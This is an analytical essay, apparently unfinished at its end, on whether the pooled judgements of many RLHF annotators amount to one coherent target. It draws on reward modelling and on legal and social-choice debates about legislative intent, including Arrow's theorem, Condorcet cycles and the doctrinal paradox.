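# Whether many annotators' intentions can yield one coherent target in training data

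## What annotators do, and what it would mean for them to share an intention

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to compare the chatbots' answers, and then train their models on the results. Each judgement an annotator records, such as "answer A is better than answer B", is a label. A training dataset pools labels from many annotators, who differ in what they want from an answer, how they read their instructions and how much care they take. Developers train a single model on this pool and commonly describe it as aligned with human preferences or human intent, which suggests that the annotators shared a single intention. They may have, or training may produce a standard that no annotator or group of annotators ever held. The target is the standard of good output that developers want the model to meet.

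The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use it alongside other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF is used mainly for the style of a model's language and for preferences that are hard to quantify. So annotators' comparisons matter most where there is no answer key, which is also where one would expect people to differ.

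### From a click to a trained model

Lambert illustrates style by comparing two replies to a user who writes that they must give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The blunt reply says, in effect, that the user will be fine and should practise, sleep and not overthink it. The warm one calls panic a normal reaction, suggests a quick practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and encourages the user to rest.

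The developer's software shows an annotator the prompt and both replies. The annotator has also received an annotation guideline, which explains in writing how to judge. The annotator clicks on the warm reply. The dataset usually stores a triple of prompt, preferred reply and rejected reply, the format set out in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some interfaces ask for more, such as a ranking of several replies. But developers often reduce rankings to chosen-and-rejected pairs because pairs are easy to train on, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), and this loses the size of the difference. The triple also omits the annotator's reason and identity. Unrecorded factors like these that affect a label are called hidden context.

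The developer mixes the triple with those from other annotators and trains the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a reply. In the last stage, the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. No annotator has to look at these replies, because the single reward model stands in for all of them. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, so it too depends on what they contain.

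To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that an annotator prefers reply i to reply j as

P(i preferred to j) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r_i and r_j are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the scores under which the recorded clicks would have been most probable. Each pair adds a loss of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which comes to about 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

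*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the model of how people choose that underlies the formula, known as a random utility model. Every reply has a latent score. An annotator comparing two replies perceives each score with some random noise added, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the reply that seems higher. A developer who fits one such model to a whole pool of annotators makes the strong assumption that they all share one scoring function, and that only noise leads two of them to choose differently on the same pair.

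A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), calls this the assumption of homogeneous feedback and contrasts it with the differences among real annotators in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement gives every annotator a reliability parameter, so that some follow the scores more closely than others. This accounts for careless annotators but not for annotators who want something else.

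Suppose a hundred annotators judge the two replies to the panicking speaker and 73 choose the warm one. The best-fitting gap between the scores is log(73/27), almost exactly 1. The gap would be the same whether every annotator would pick the warm reply about three times in four, or 73 of them always chose warmth and 27 never did. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of annotator a mixed pool contains, and that identifying them requires annotators to rank three or more replies at once. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on annotators who use a 0–100 scale in different ways, similarly argues that naive pooling fits an average annotator who corresponds to no individual.

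### One click, three reasons

Disagreement among annotators is the obvious problem for the assumption of a single scoring function, but agreement can mislead too. Suppose three annotators, Ana, Bashir and Carol, all choose the warm reply, and all three would call it the more helpful one. Ana chose it because it comforts the user, Bashir because it gives the user something to do tonight, and Carol because it informs the user that panic before a talk is normal. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels measure preferences at all, presents these three readings of "helpful" (emotionally supportive, actionable and informative) as different constructs that share a label.

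The dataset now holds three identical triples, so any measure of agreement would be perfect. Then a user who cannot sleep writes in, and the two replies are a paragraph of sympathy and a terse checklist. Ana picks the sympathy, Bashir picks the checklist, and Carol picks whichever taught her more. No one could have predicted this split from the first three labels. Two annotators who both value practical advice may also choose different replies, because one of them doubts that a panicking person will manage a practice run.

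The three may also differ in the kind of mental state behind their choices. Ana may simply like warm replies and want one herself. Or she may prefer bluntness for herself but believe the warm reply is better for the person who asked, and that belief, unlike a preference, can be false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an annotator who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. The label is mistaken if it records a belief about which answer is correct, but not if it records what the annotator likes. The belief may also concern someone else's mind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to infer what the author of each prompt had wanted, and acknowledged that annotators could infer this wrongly.

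Ana may instead intend to apply the guideline. If it puts acknowledging the user's feelings above brevity, she can click accordingly whatever she thinks of the rule, and a new guideline would change her click immediately. Where the guideline doesn't cover a case, she may guess what her employer wants, and that guess will shift with feedback and with fear of losing the work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they collected reflected the instructions, the people who gave them and the setting of a paid job. Finally, she may just want to finish. Her click then depends on which reply is longer or on the left, and it may express no view at all, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

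Strictly speaking, only some of these are intentions. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as following a rule. A preference ranks options, and a belief represents how things are. Dataset designers can specify which of these states they want to capture. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) separates descriptive annotation, which surveys what individual annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them all to encode one belief written into the guideline, and urges designers to pick one. Choosing one defines the annotators' task but doesn't guarantee that they follow it. The data seldom show whether they do, because annotators do not normally record which part of the guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes the link between guideline and label as lost during annotation.

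Not every label is suspect for these reasons. In the simple picture, people have preferences, the task captures them and pooling cancels the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that this is a fair approximation when annotators understand the criterion alike, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a plainly good reply and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. In such comparisons, the different states also tend to produce the same click, so it hardly matters which one produced it.

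### When a target is one, and when it is coherent

The training data has a single target if one standard settles every comparison, no matter who judges it. Suppose Ana judges her items by one standard and Bashir judges his by another. The dataset then contains two targets, and swapping the two annotators' assignments would have produced different labels for the same replies.

Coherence is a separate requirement from sharing a target, since Ana and Bashir could each be coherent without having one target between them. A coherent target ranks outputs without contradiction, so it never puts A over B, B over C and C over A. It also gives consistent answers to logically linked questions. An annotator who believes that any medical reply without a warning is harmful, and accepts that a particular medical reply has no warning, but still calls it harmless, has an incoherent standard even if it contains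 no cycle. A single annotator can fail in either way. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes, one person's choices can run in a circle when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

A reward model always passes the ranking test because it gives each reply a numerical score. It will put any set of replies to a prompt in order, even if the clicks it was trained on were cyclical or random. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the annotators had a coherent standard. Training recovers a target only if the annotators, or whoever instructed them, had one before the fitting began; otherwise, the fitting creates it.

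Even annotators who applied exactly the same standard might not share an intention in the philosophical sense. In 1990 John Searle contrasted picnickers who each run for shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same run as part of a routine. Both groups move alike, but only the dancers are doing something together. They have a shared intention, which means that their intentions interlock and each intends that they act together on a common plan. A collective intention is any intention properly ascribed to the group, and not only to its members one by one. Philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to anything more than interlocking intentions like the dancers'. Annotators working through separate queues look rather like the picnickers. That may be enough for training, since the data will reflect a single standard if they all apply the same one. But nothing commits them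 to a common answer when they meet a new kind of prompt.

### Three roles for an annotator

How much of this matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play, and what there is to recover from their labels differs with the role.

When annotators act as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The target is the answer the designers would give, so designers who disagree with a label have no reason to keep it. The private standards of Ana, Bashir and Carol matter only as sources of error, which the developer can detect by comparing the annotators' labels with the designers' own. Differences among annotators therefore don't make the target incoherent, but differences among designers still could, since there are usually several of them.

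Annotators can instead supply evidence. Sometimes the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a drug. The fact does not depend on what any annotator intends, so annotators with very different motives could still identify it, provided enough of them know the subject. In other cases the evidence concerns what a community thinks, such as whether it finds an expression offensive, and the goal is to recover the spread of opinion. If 60% of people take offence, that percentage is the finding, and the single label "offensive" leaves most of it out. Coyne therefore holds that high agreement among annotators is a sensible check on evidence about facts but not on evidence about a community's views.

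The last role is authority. Labels in this role give developers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the labels are correct. Coyne thinks no single annotator has this authority. A group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to respect its decisions. He would ask such a group, for example, whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. No standard exists until the group decides. The labels and the rule for combining them create it, much as an election creates a winner, so the choice of rule becomes a question of fairness.

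These roles describe what developers may do with labels, but annotators may not have the same role in mind when they label. An annotator who guesses what the employer wants is doing what extension calls for. If the labels are meant as evidence about a community, the same guess contaminates them, because the dataset then measures what annotators think their employer wants. If annotators are meant to have authority, guessing defeats the purpose of letting them decide. Coyne finds that most published instructions don't specify the role. An annotator told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the community's. He also argues that pipelines mix incompatible roles. If he is right, the annotators who labeled a single dataset may have been answering different questions.

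### The legislature as a comparison

Coyne likens annotators with authority to a "mini-legislature". Legislatures are also the best-studied case of whether many minds can have one intention. When a statute is ambiguous, courts may ask what the legislature intended and look for the answer in amendments, committee reports and floor debates. But the members who voted for it may have had reasons as different as Ana's, Bashir's and Carol's, or no view on the disputed point. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether "the intention of the legislature" then refers to anything. Their arguments apply to annotators to the extent that they depend on many minds producing one result.

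Annotators differ from legislators in that they don't all vote on the same thing. A legislative majority has at least agreed to the same text, whatever else its members had in mind. But Ana may see replies about stage fright and Bashir replies about tax, and there may be no sentence that both have considered. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for reasons of cost, most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. The typical item in such data has no majority because only one person judged it. The reward model interpolates the pool's "preference" across the dataset from individuals who mostly never judged the same item.

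Legislators can debate and amend a bill before they vote on it as a whole, under a rule they know in advance. Annotators have no such say over the pooled data or the reward model trained on it. Developers decide how to clean, weight and combine the labels, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* observes that they do not always document or share how they did it. The guideline is the closest thing annotators have to a common text, but they typically receive it from their employer. In that respect, they resemble officials applying a statute more than the legislators who enacted it.

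Annotators' intentions are in one way easier to infer than legislators'. A legislator votes once on a bill, and that vote reveals little about the reason for it. InstructGPT's reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors, or roughly 800 prompts each if the work had been divided evenly. Over that many prompts, Bashir's preference for practical steps would be distinguishable from Ana's preference for sympathy, provided the developer had recorded who made each choice.

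## The view that a group of annotators has no single intention

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that knowing what every member of a legislature intended would not reveal what the legislature as a group intended. A judge with that knowledge would still have to decide whose intentions counted and how to combine them, and the members' intentions would not settle either question. By the same argument, even a developer who recorded who made each choice, and could work out from thousands of clicks what every annotator wanted, would still have to make those two decisions.

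Many lawyers share Dworkin's doubt. Manning, in *Inside Congress’s Mind* (2015), finds it in schools of thought that otherwise disagree about how judges should read statutes. Textualists, who ask how a reasonable person would understand the words, call the search for what Congress really meant "a wild-goose chase". Legal realists used the doubt to argue that judges inevitably make policy when they apply unclear statutes. The Legal Process school tells judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people with reasonable purposes, but it never claimed that this presumption showed what legislators actually thought. Manning treats "legislative intent" as a metaphor. On his view, the rival schools are arguing about how to attribute a decision to a body that has no mental state.

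Sceptics make three arguments. A group's members may have so many kinds of mental state that no one can say which kind counts. Most members may have no view on the case in dispute. Even if each member's views are consistent, combining them may produce an inconsistent whole. Jeffrey Pojanowski, in a 2025 review for Jotwell, adds a "one mind" problem, which is that there seems to be no single subject who could hold the group's intention. Answering one of these arguments does not necessarily answer the others.

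### Too many states of mind

Dworkin first asked whose thoughts fix the intention behind a statute, and whether they include those of the legislators who voted against it, the officials who drafted it, the president who signed it and the lobbyists who pressed for it. Similar questions arise for labels. Someone at the company wrote the guideline, users wrote many of the prompts, and the developer may have discarded the work of annotators who failed a quality check. The labels don't show whether these people's intentions count toward the group's intention.

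He then listed ways to combine the thoughts that do count. On a "majority" approach, the group intends whatever a faction large enough to pass the statute by itself intends. On a "plurality" approach, the largest faction's view prevails even if the other factions together outnumber it. On a "representative" approach, the group's intention is that of an imagined average member, whose view is close to most members' views and identical to none. Suppose nine annotators judge replies to anxious users, and four look for comfort, three for practical steps and two for information. The group has no intention on the majority approach and intends comfort on the plurality approach. On the representative approach, the average member wants some of all three, much like the average annotator in *PEBS*.

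Even one member's vote can express several mental states. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, attributes to Dworkin and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle the point that a legislator may vote from personal taste, from a considered value judgement or from a guess about what constituents want. Ana's click on the warm reply is just as ambiguous. If every such state counts, the group has many intentions at once, so somebody would have to choose which state counts for the group to have a single intention.

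Better information does not remove the choice. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. The staff thought committee reports were at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how members understand a bill. Manning accepts this finding but denies that it identifies Congress's intention, because members still chose to vote on the text. Similarly, a developer who interviewed every annotator might learn that most go by a feeling of warmth and consult the guideline only when stuck. The developer would still have to decide whether the target is the feeling or the guideline.

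A developer can tell annotators in advance to apply the guideline and ignore their own tastes, whereas a court cannot instruct a legislature that has already voted. If the annotators comply, it is clear which mental state counts, but only because the developer chose it, not because it was found among the annotators. Coyne's finding that most published instructions leave the annotator's role unspecified suggests that for many datasets nobody has made that choice.

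### No view on the disputed case

Max Radin, a legal realist, gave the classic version of the next argument in *Statutory Interpretation* (1930), which Manning quotes at length. Statutes use general terms, while lawsuits concern particular situations that those terms may or may not cover. Radin thought it almost impossible that several hundred legislators had the same situations in mind when they voted, and even less likely that they had all thought of the one that later reached court and decided it the same way. The bill's drafters might have had a definite view, but the hundreds of members who approved the draft merely acquiesced, and people do that for all sorts of reasons.

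Radin doubted both that a legislature has an intention and that anyone could know it. He held that even if every member had thought the same thing, their votes would not show what it was. So he did not need to assume that a legislature's intention is the sum of its members' intentions, and *Legislative Intent*, a later article on the dispute, defends him against the charge that he did. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who founded the Legal Process school, agreed that in a hard case the legislature had probably given the matter no particular thought. Justice Antonin Scalia, a textualist, claimed that no legislative intent exists on 99.99 percent of the interpretive issues that reach the courts, though the figure is rhetorical.

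The word "harmless" in a guideline is general in the way Radin had in mind. Forty annotators may all accept it without having considered whether a reply explaining how to pick the lock on one's own shed is harmless. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance, independently of the others, of having considered the case and reached a particular verdict. The chance that all forty did so is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. This calculation favours the sceptic because it requires unanimity, which Tan and other defenders of aggregated intent do not, and because it treats the annotators as independent although they have all read the same guideline.

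Unlike legislators, annotators judge particular cases that they have just looked at, so Radin's complaint does not apply to the person who labelled a pair. It still applies to everyone else in the pool, and in InstructGPT's data most comparisons had only one annotator. It applies to the whole pool when the finished model writes a reply that no annotator has seen. The developer then needs to know what the group would have decided if it had considered the case. Hart and Sacks saw no good basis on which a court could answer that question about a legislature.

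Still, a person can have a standard that covers cases they have never considered. Bashir wants practical steps, so we can predict that he would prefer a checklist to a page of sympathy in a conversation he has not read, and he would recognise that prediction as correct. Radin's requirement that legislators have had the particular case in mind is therefore too strict. His argument holds where annotators' standards do not settle a case, as may be true of the lock, or where standards that gave the same answer on past cases give different answers on a new one. A developer can ask the annotators about the new case, whereas a court usually cannot ask the legislature. But the annotators may form their views on the spot, and those views would be weak evidence of what they intended when they labelled the original data.

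### Consistent annotators, inconsistent majorities

Even if every annotator has a settled view on every reply, and everyone agrees which kind of view counts, the group may still lack a coherent target. Suppose there are three possible replies to a user who cannot sleep: A is sympathetic, B is practical and C is informative. Ana ranks them A, B, C; Bashir ranks them B, C, A; and Carol ranks them C, A, B. The table shows how they vote on each pair.

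| Comparison | Ana | Bashir | Carol | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

Three annotators can each rank replies A, B and C without contradicting themselves, while majorities of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whichever reply the developer picks as best, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative to it. A reward model's scores cannot reproduce the cycle.

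When preferences cycle, the procedure can decide the result. Lupia and McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation* (2005), go through the possible voting orders. If A first meets B and the winner then meets C, C wins. Starting with A against C makes B the winner, and starting with B against C makes A the winner. A team that compared each new draft with the best one so far could therefore end up with any of the three replies, without any annotator changing their mind. Richard McKelvey proved a more general result in 1976. He represented policies as points in a two-dimensional space and assumed that each voter chooses the option closer to their own ideal point. Enough majority votes in the right order can then lead to any point, including points far from every voter's ideal.

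Shepsle built on such results in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), which Lupia and McCubbins quote. He argued that once members' preferences show "a modicum of diversity", majority voting need not produce a consistent ranking, and often no option will be collectively best. He concluded that legislative intent is an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". If the same members with the same wishes could have passed a different statute had the votes been taken in a different order, the statute they passed is poor evidence of what they jointly wanted.

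Majorities can also contradict themselves about a single reply. Suppose Ana, Bashir and Carol agree that a reply is acceptable if and only if it is accurate and harmless. They judge one reply as follows.

| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Bashir | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator has correctly applied the rule that a good reply must be both accurate and harmless. But one majority calls the reply accurate, another calls it harmless, and a majority still rejects it overall. This is the doctrinal paradox, which grew out of work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in the 1980s on courts with several judges. A developer who collects a separate label for each criterion, takes the majorities and then applies the rule will treat the reply as good, while one who asks only for an overall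 verdict will treat it as bad.

The gap between approval on each criterion and approval overall can grow with the number of criteria. Suppose 100 annotators judge a reply for accuracy, harmlessness and relevance, and a different 20 find fault on each criterion. Then 80 annotators approve of the reply on any given criterion, but only 40 find it acceptable overall. Christian List and Philip Pettit later proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting to any aggregation rule that meets a few natural conditions.

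### What Arrow's theorem rules out

For rankings, too, one might hope that a better rule than majority voting would avoid the trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule avoids it altogether. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people, each of whom ranks the same three or more options, with ties allowed. An aggregation rule takes in these rankings and returns the group's preference on every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

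- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
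- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the three rankings of A, B and C show. The Borda count, which awards points by position, always produces a ranking but fails independence, because the group's preference between two replies depends partly on where people place the others. Suppose each annotator ranks four replies, giving 4 points to the first, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. Ana ranks them A, B, C, D, while Bashir and Carol both rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If Ana then moves B to the bottom of her list, A beats B by 10 points to 9, even though each annotator still prefers the same one of the two.

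The theorem shows that no rule can satisfy all five conditions for every combination of members' preferences. A given group, or even most groups, may still be coherent. Lupia and McCubbins stress that a single combination of rankings can disqualify a rule, even if it never occurs in practice. Three people can rank three replies without ties in 216 combined ways, and only 12 of these give a Condorcet cycle. If every combination were equally likely, cycles would occur about 6% of the time. Annotators do not rank at random, so the real rate could be higher or lower, and the theorem does not help estimate it. Shepsle's claim that a best option will "often" be missing therefore needs separate support.

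Arrow's framework also leaves out information that annotators could provide. If they grade each reply, say from "terrible" to "excellent", the developer can rank replies by their median grade. With an odd number of annotators, this method satisfies all five conditions once they are restated for grades, but it works only if a grade means much the same to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people may have very different thresholds for calling something "good", a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. *PEBS* describes annotators who use a 0–100 scale in different ways, so a developer cannot assume that collecting grades solves the problem.

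### How far the replies to the mathematics go

Arrow did not think his theorem discredited any particular institution. In a remark Tan quotes, he accepted that failing the theorem's conditions was a legitimate criticism of elections, legislatures and courts, but added that "since it is universal, it does not serve as a sharp distinction". Tan infers that lawyers who accept election results and majority court rulings have no special reason to worry when the same mathematics applies to legislative intent.

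This is a good defence of pooling labels as a way to reach a decision, but it gives less support to the claim that pooling recovers something the annotators already intended. An election needs a winner, and a fair procedure can provide one even if the voters had no common will beforehand. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, similarly distinguishes "the people prefer party L" from "a democratic rule ranked party L first". Someone can accept the second statement while rejecting all talk of a popular will.

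Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey answer the sceptics more directly by pointing to cases where cycles cannot occur. According to Tan's summary, they cite roll-call votes as evidence that members of Congress can be placed on a single scale from liberal to conservative. The argument relies on a result Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the options lie along one line, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first.

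Suppose three replies differ only in length. Ana likes short replies, Carol likes long ones, and Bashir likes medium ones but prefers short to long. The medium reply beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the short reply beats the long one by the same margin, so the group has a consistent ranking. A cycle would require somebody to rank the medium reply last. In the Condorcet example, each reply is somebody's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle of a scale, at least one annotator's preferences will not fit that scale.

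Whether annotators fit on a single scale probably depends on what they disagree about. A single scale is plausible if they disagree about how cautious or how long a reply should be. It is less plausible if one annotator wants comfort, another wants practical steps and a third wants information, because none of these lies between the other two. Roll-call votes in Congress do not show whether annotators fit on one scale. Some political scientists think that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to a single scale, but annotators who work through separate queues do not deliberate. Even a single scale of replies would not prevent the doctrinal paradox, which can arise with only one reply.

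Another answer is that cycles hardly ever happen. Shepsle and Weingast (2012) recall in *Why so much stability?* that the economist Gordon Tullock was already complaining in the 1960s that "a phantom" had stalked the classrooms of economics and political science. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie reviewed a large body of statistical studies and re-examined historical cases. Tan quotes his verdict that the predictions of the "chaos model" fail in experiments with human subjects and "utterly lack realism". Lupia and McCubbins suggest that collective choices might be stable because real people, who have limited time and are unsure of the consequences, often leave a decision alone. McKelvey's voters, by contrast, can call another vote without spending time or effort and always know what each option will bring.

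These findings weaken Shepsle's case about Congress but have little bearing on annotators. Tired legislators may let a statute stand even if a majority would prefer another, so its survival doesn't show that their preferences were free of cycles. Annotators can't reopen a result, because the developer chooses the comparisons and runs the training. Any stability in the outcome may therefore come from the developer's procedure. To look for cycles directly, a developer would need several annotators to compare the same three replies, because data with one judge per pair cannot show whether majority preferences would form a cycle.

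Ingham argues that the idea of a popular will fails even if cycles are rare. He imagines a fair election among three decent candidates in which the voters' preferences form a cycle. If a result is legitimate only when no majority prefers someone else, no candidate can legitimately win, which he finds absurd. The case may never arise, but he holds that a principle about what the people want must give sensible results in possible situations as well as actual ones. A developer who defines the target as "whatever most annotators prefer" has a similar problem, since the definition has to cover prompts nobody has written yet. The developer could reasonably say that the annotators sometimes have no collective preference, but then the target has gaps, and training will still produce scores for the cases in them.

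Nevin Johnson, writing in the Campbell Law Review (2024), thinks the sceptics make a more basic mistake by confusing preferences with intentions. A committee that prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A can still adopt one of them and intend to carry it out. But Johnson grants that Arrow's theorem causes trouble for the most popular "counterfactual" tests of legislative intent, which depend on what a legislature would have intended about a question it did not resolve. Scoring a new reply with a reward model raises much the same sort of question. Annotators have not adopted a plan together, so developers can make little use of Johnson's distinction unless the guideline counts as one.

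### What the sceptics establish about annotators

The argument from inconsistent majorities shows that some groups of annotators have no coherent collective preference, and that developers cannot rule this out with a cleverer way of combining rankings. How often this happens is an empirical question. The doctrinal paradox is probably the more practical worry, because developers who judge replies on several criteria must decide whether to combine the annotators' verdicts on each criterion or their overall verdicts. Either method can give a coherent target, but that target may contradict what a majority thinks on some question.

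The argument from too many mental states holds up best, because it does not depend on annotators disagreeing. It applies even to the identical labels that Ana, Bashir and Carol gave for the panicking speaker. It also makes Radin's argument a serious problem for training, because if the three had shared a reason for choosing the warm reply, that reason would often have settled cases they had never considered.

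Some groups of annotators may still share an intention, wanting the same thing for the same reason, and a clear guideline may bring other groups close to this. Showing that a group shares an intention requires evidence of why its members chose as they did, such as their recorded reasons or their choices on new cases where the likely reasons would favor different replies.

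## The view that what most annotators intend is what the group intends

The members of a group rarely all want the same thing for the same reason, but Tan thinks the group can still have an intention. He defends aggregated intent, the theory that a group intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend. He assumes that a majority is large enough but leaves the exact rule open, since people can theorise about democracy without first settling on a voting system. Under a majority rule, a group of 40 annotators takes "helpful" to favour practical advice if 25 of them do, even if the other 15 disagree.

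In one of Tan's examples, a small team writes a slogan and an accompanying strategy for a marketing committee, and the full committee then votes to approve the slogan. Tan thinks we might say that the committee's intention for the slogan was the team's strategy, even though most members did not help devise it.

Tan thinks earlier defenders of the theory relied on two assumptions without properly defending them. The first is that every member has intentions about what a bill will do, beyond an intention to pass its words. The second is that the aggregate of these intentions, once someone has worked it out, is the group's own intention. He weakens the first assumption and defends the second.

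### Members who have not studied the bill

Tan concedes that legislators often vote on bills they know little about. His view requires many of them, but not all, to understand a bill's general policy or its key provisions. Some aggregation rules ignore members who have no view. But he accepts that three informed legislators could hardly supply the intention of a parliament in which 200 others had not thought about the bill, so he has to show that more than a few legislators are informed.

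Part of his answer is that parliaments are organised to spread it. Drawing on the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, he points out that committees and senior politicians narrow the options before a vote, and that party leaders' recommendations reduce a many-sided issue to a single choice. Members who want to know what a bill is for can also find out easily from explanatory notes and ministers' speeches, though nothing guarantees that every member will.

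The other part is deference. Tan considers a legislator who votes without doing any research. The legislator may be obeying a party leader, following the party, relying on limited or false information, or voting at random. Only random voting leaves no intention to aggregate, and Tan thinks it is rare because it would not help anyone's career. Legislators who follow a leader or a party intend the bill to do whatever its experts intend it to do, even if they never think of it in those terms.

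In his example, four of the five experts who drafted a bill intend a provision to mean p. In parliament, 10 legislators think it means p, 10 think it means q, and 40 members of the party that introduced the bill have not thought carefully about it. If those 40 defer to the experts, p wins 50 to 10, whereas p and q would tie without them.

This works only if the experts have a view for others to adopt. Tan cites a study of British drafting in which a department wanted to make it illegal for unqualified people to become mechanics. The government's drafting lawyers advised licensing the work instead, which left out dangerous repairs done without pay. The department then had to revise its own policy documents. People who argue at that level of detail probably have intentions about what the bill will cover. Shepsle objects that such a system amounts to rule by senior members. Tan answers that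 this objection would count equally against any bill a senior party member introduces.

Deference can also change what a vote means. In 2015 an Australian senator proposed an amendment to make clear that a migration law did not permit acts that were otherwise illegal in Australia. A senior government senator replied that the law already had that effect, the opposition accepted this, and the Senate rejected the amendment. Tan infers that the Senate did not want to permit illegal acts, because most senators probably accepted what their leaders had told them. Someone who saw only the vote might conclude the opposite. A label that rejects a reply can mislead in the same way if nobody recorded what the annotator had been told.

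### When a few can speak for the rest

Solan (2005), in *Private Language, Public Laws*, explains why it can be fair to attribute a few members' intentions to the whole group. He imagines a married couple, the Rossis. Adela plans all their holidays and Mario goes along. Their friends can truthfully say that the Rossis are planning a trip to Virginia, although Mario knows almost nothing about it. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Solan argues that Adela's plans count as the couple's because she and Mario agreed to this in advance. If Mario decided to go fishing that week instead, he would be breaking a commitment.

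Suppose the Rossis lose their directions on the way and forget the name of the town. Adela asks at a petrol station for a small town with antique shops, because the shops were part of her plan. Mario has no reason to object, since he made no plan of his own. Solan thinks courts do something similar when they use a committee's report to interpret an unclear statute. The committee worked out the details, and the other members had accepted that arrangement. A stray remark by one legislator doesn't count in the same way, because nobody gave that person the job of speaking for the rest.

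Solan offers some evidence that legislators accept the arrangement. A study by William Eskridge found Congress far more likely to overturn court decisions that relied on a statute's plain words than those that relied on its legislative history or purpose. This is suggestive, but Congress may leave a decision alone for lack of time. Solan also cites psychological experiments in which people readily explained a group's actions by its reasons when the group seemed to deliberate and act as a unit, such as the faculty of a university department. They did so less for a scattered category, such as department chairpersons across the United States. The experiments help explain why people naturally talk of legislative intent, but they might do so even if groups had no intentions.

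Members can also share a plan for different reasons. In another version of the story, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, the Rossis plan the trip together and jointly intend to go to Virginia, though Mario wants the mountains and Adela wants the antiques. But if the inn were full and they had to choose between a cabin in the hills and a room above an antique shop, their joint intention to visit Virginia would not settle which to take. Ana, Bashir and Carol are in much the same position when they face a new prompt.

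### Strangers running to one shelter

Even if most members have the same intention, it may not belong to the group. Most lecturers in a law school might prefer black to other colours, but it would be odd to say that the law school prefers black. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins, who traces legislative intent to a plan that all the members share, gives the example of picnickers who all run to the same shelter in the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* credits the case to Searle. Every picnicker intends to reach the shelter, but they do not act as a group or have a group intention. Ekins concludes that counting intentions cannot distinguish those that merely coincide from those that people hold jointly.

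Tan replies with what he calls minimalist theories of group intent, which apply to loose groups with little organisation or communication. On these theories, such a group can have an intention if there is a collective goal or event and the members intend to contribute to it, even if they do not all know one another's aims. His main example is the Stonewall riots, which followed a police raid on a gay and lesbian bar. Nobody planned the riots, and the rioters did not know one another or discuss why they were rioting. They were still doing something together, unlike drinkers in a pub brawl, some of whom are defending themselves while others are trying to leave.

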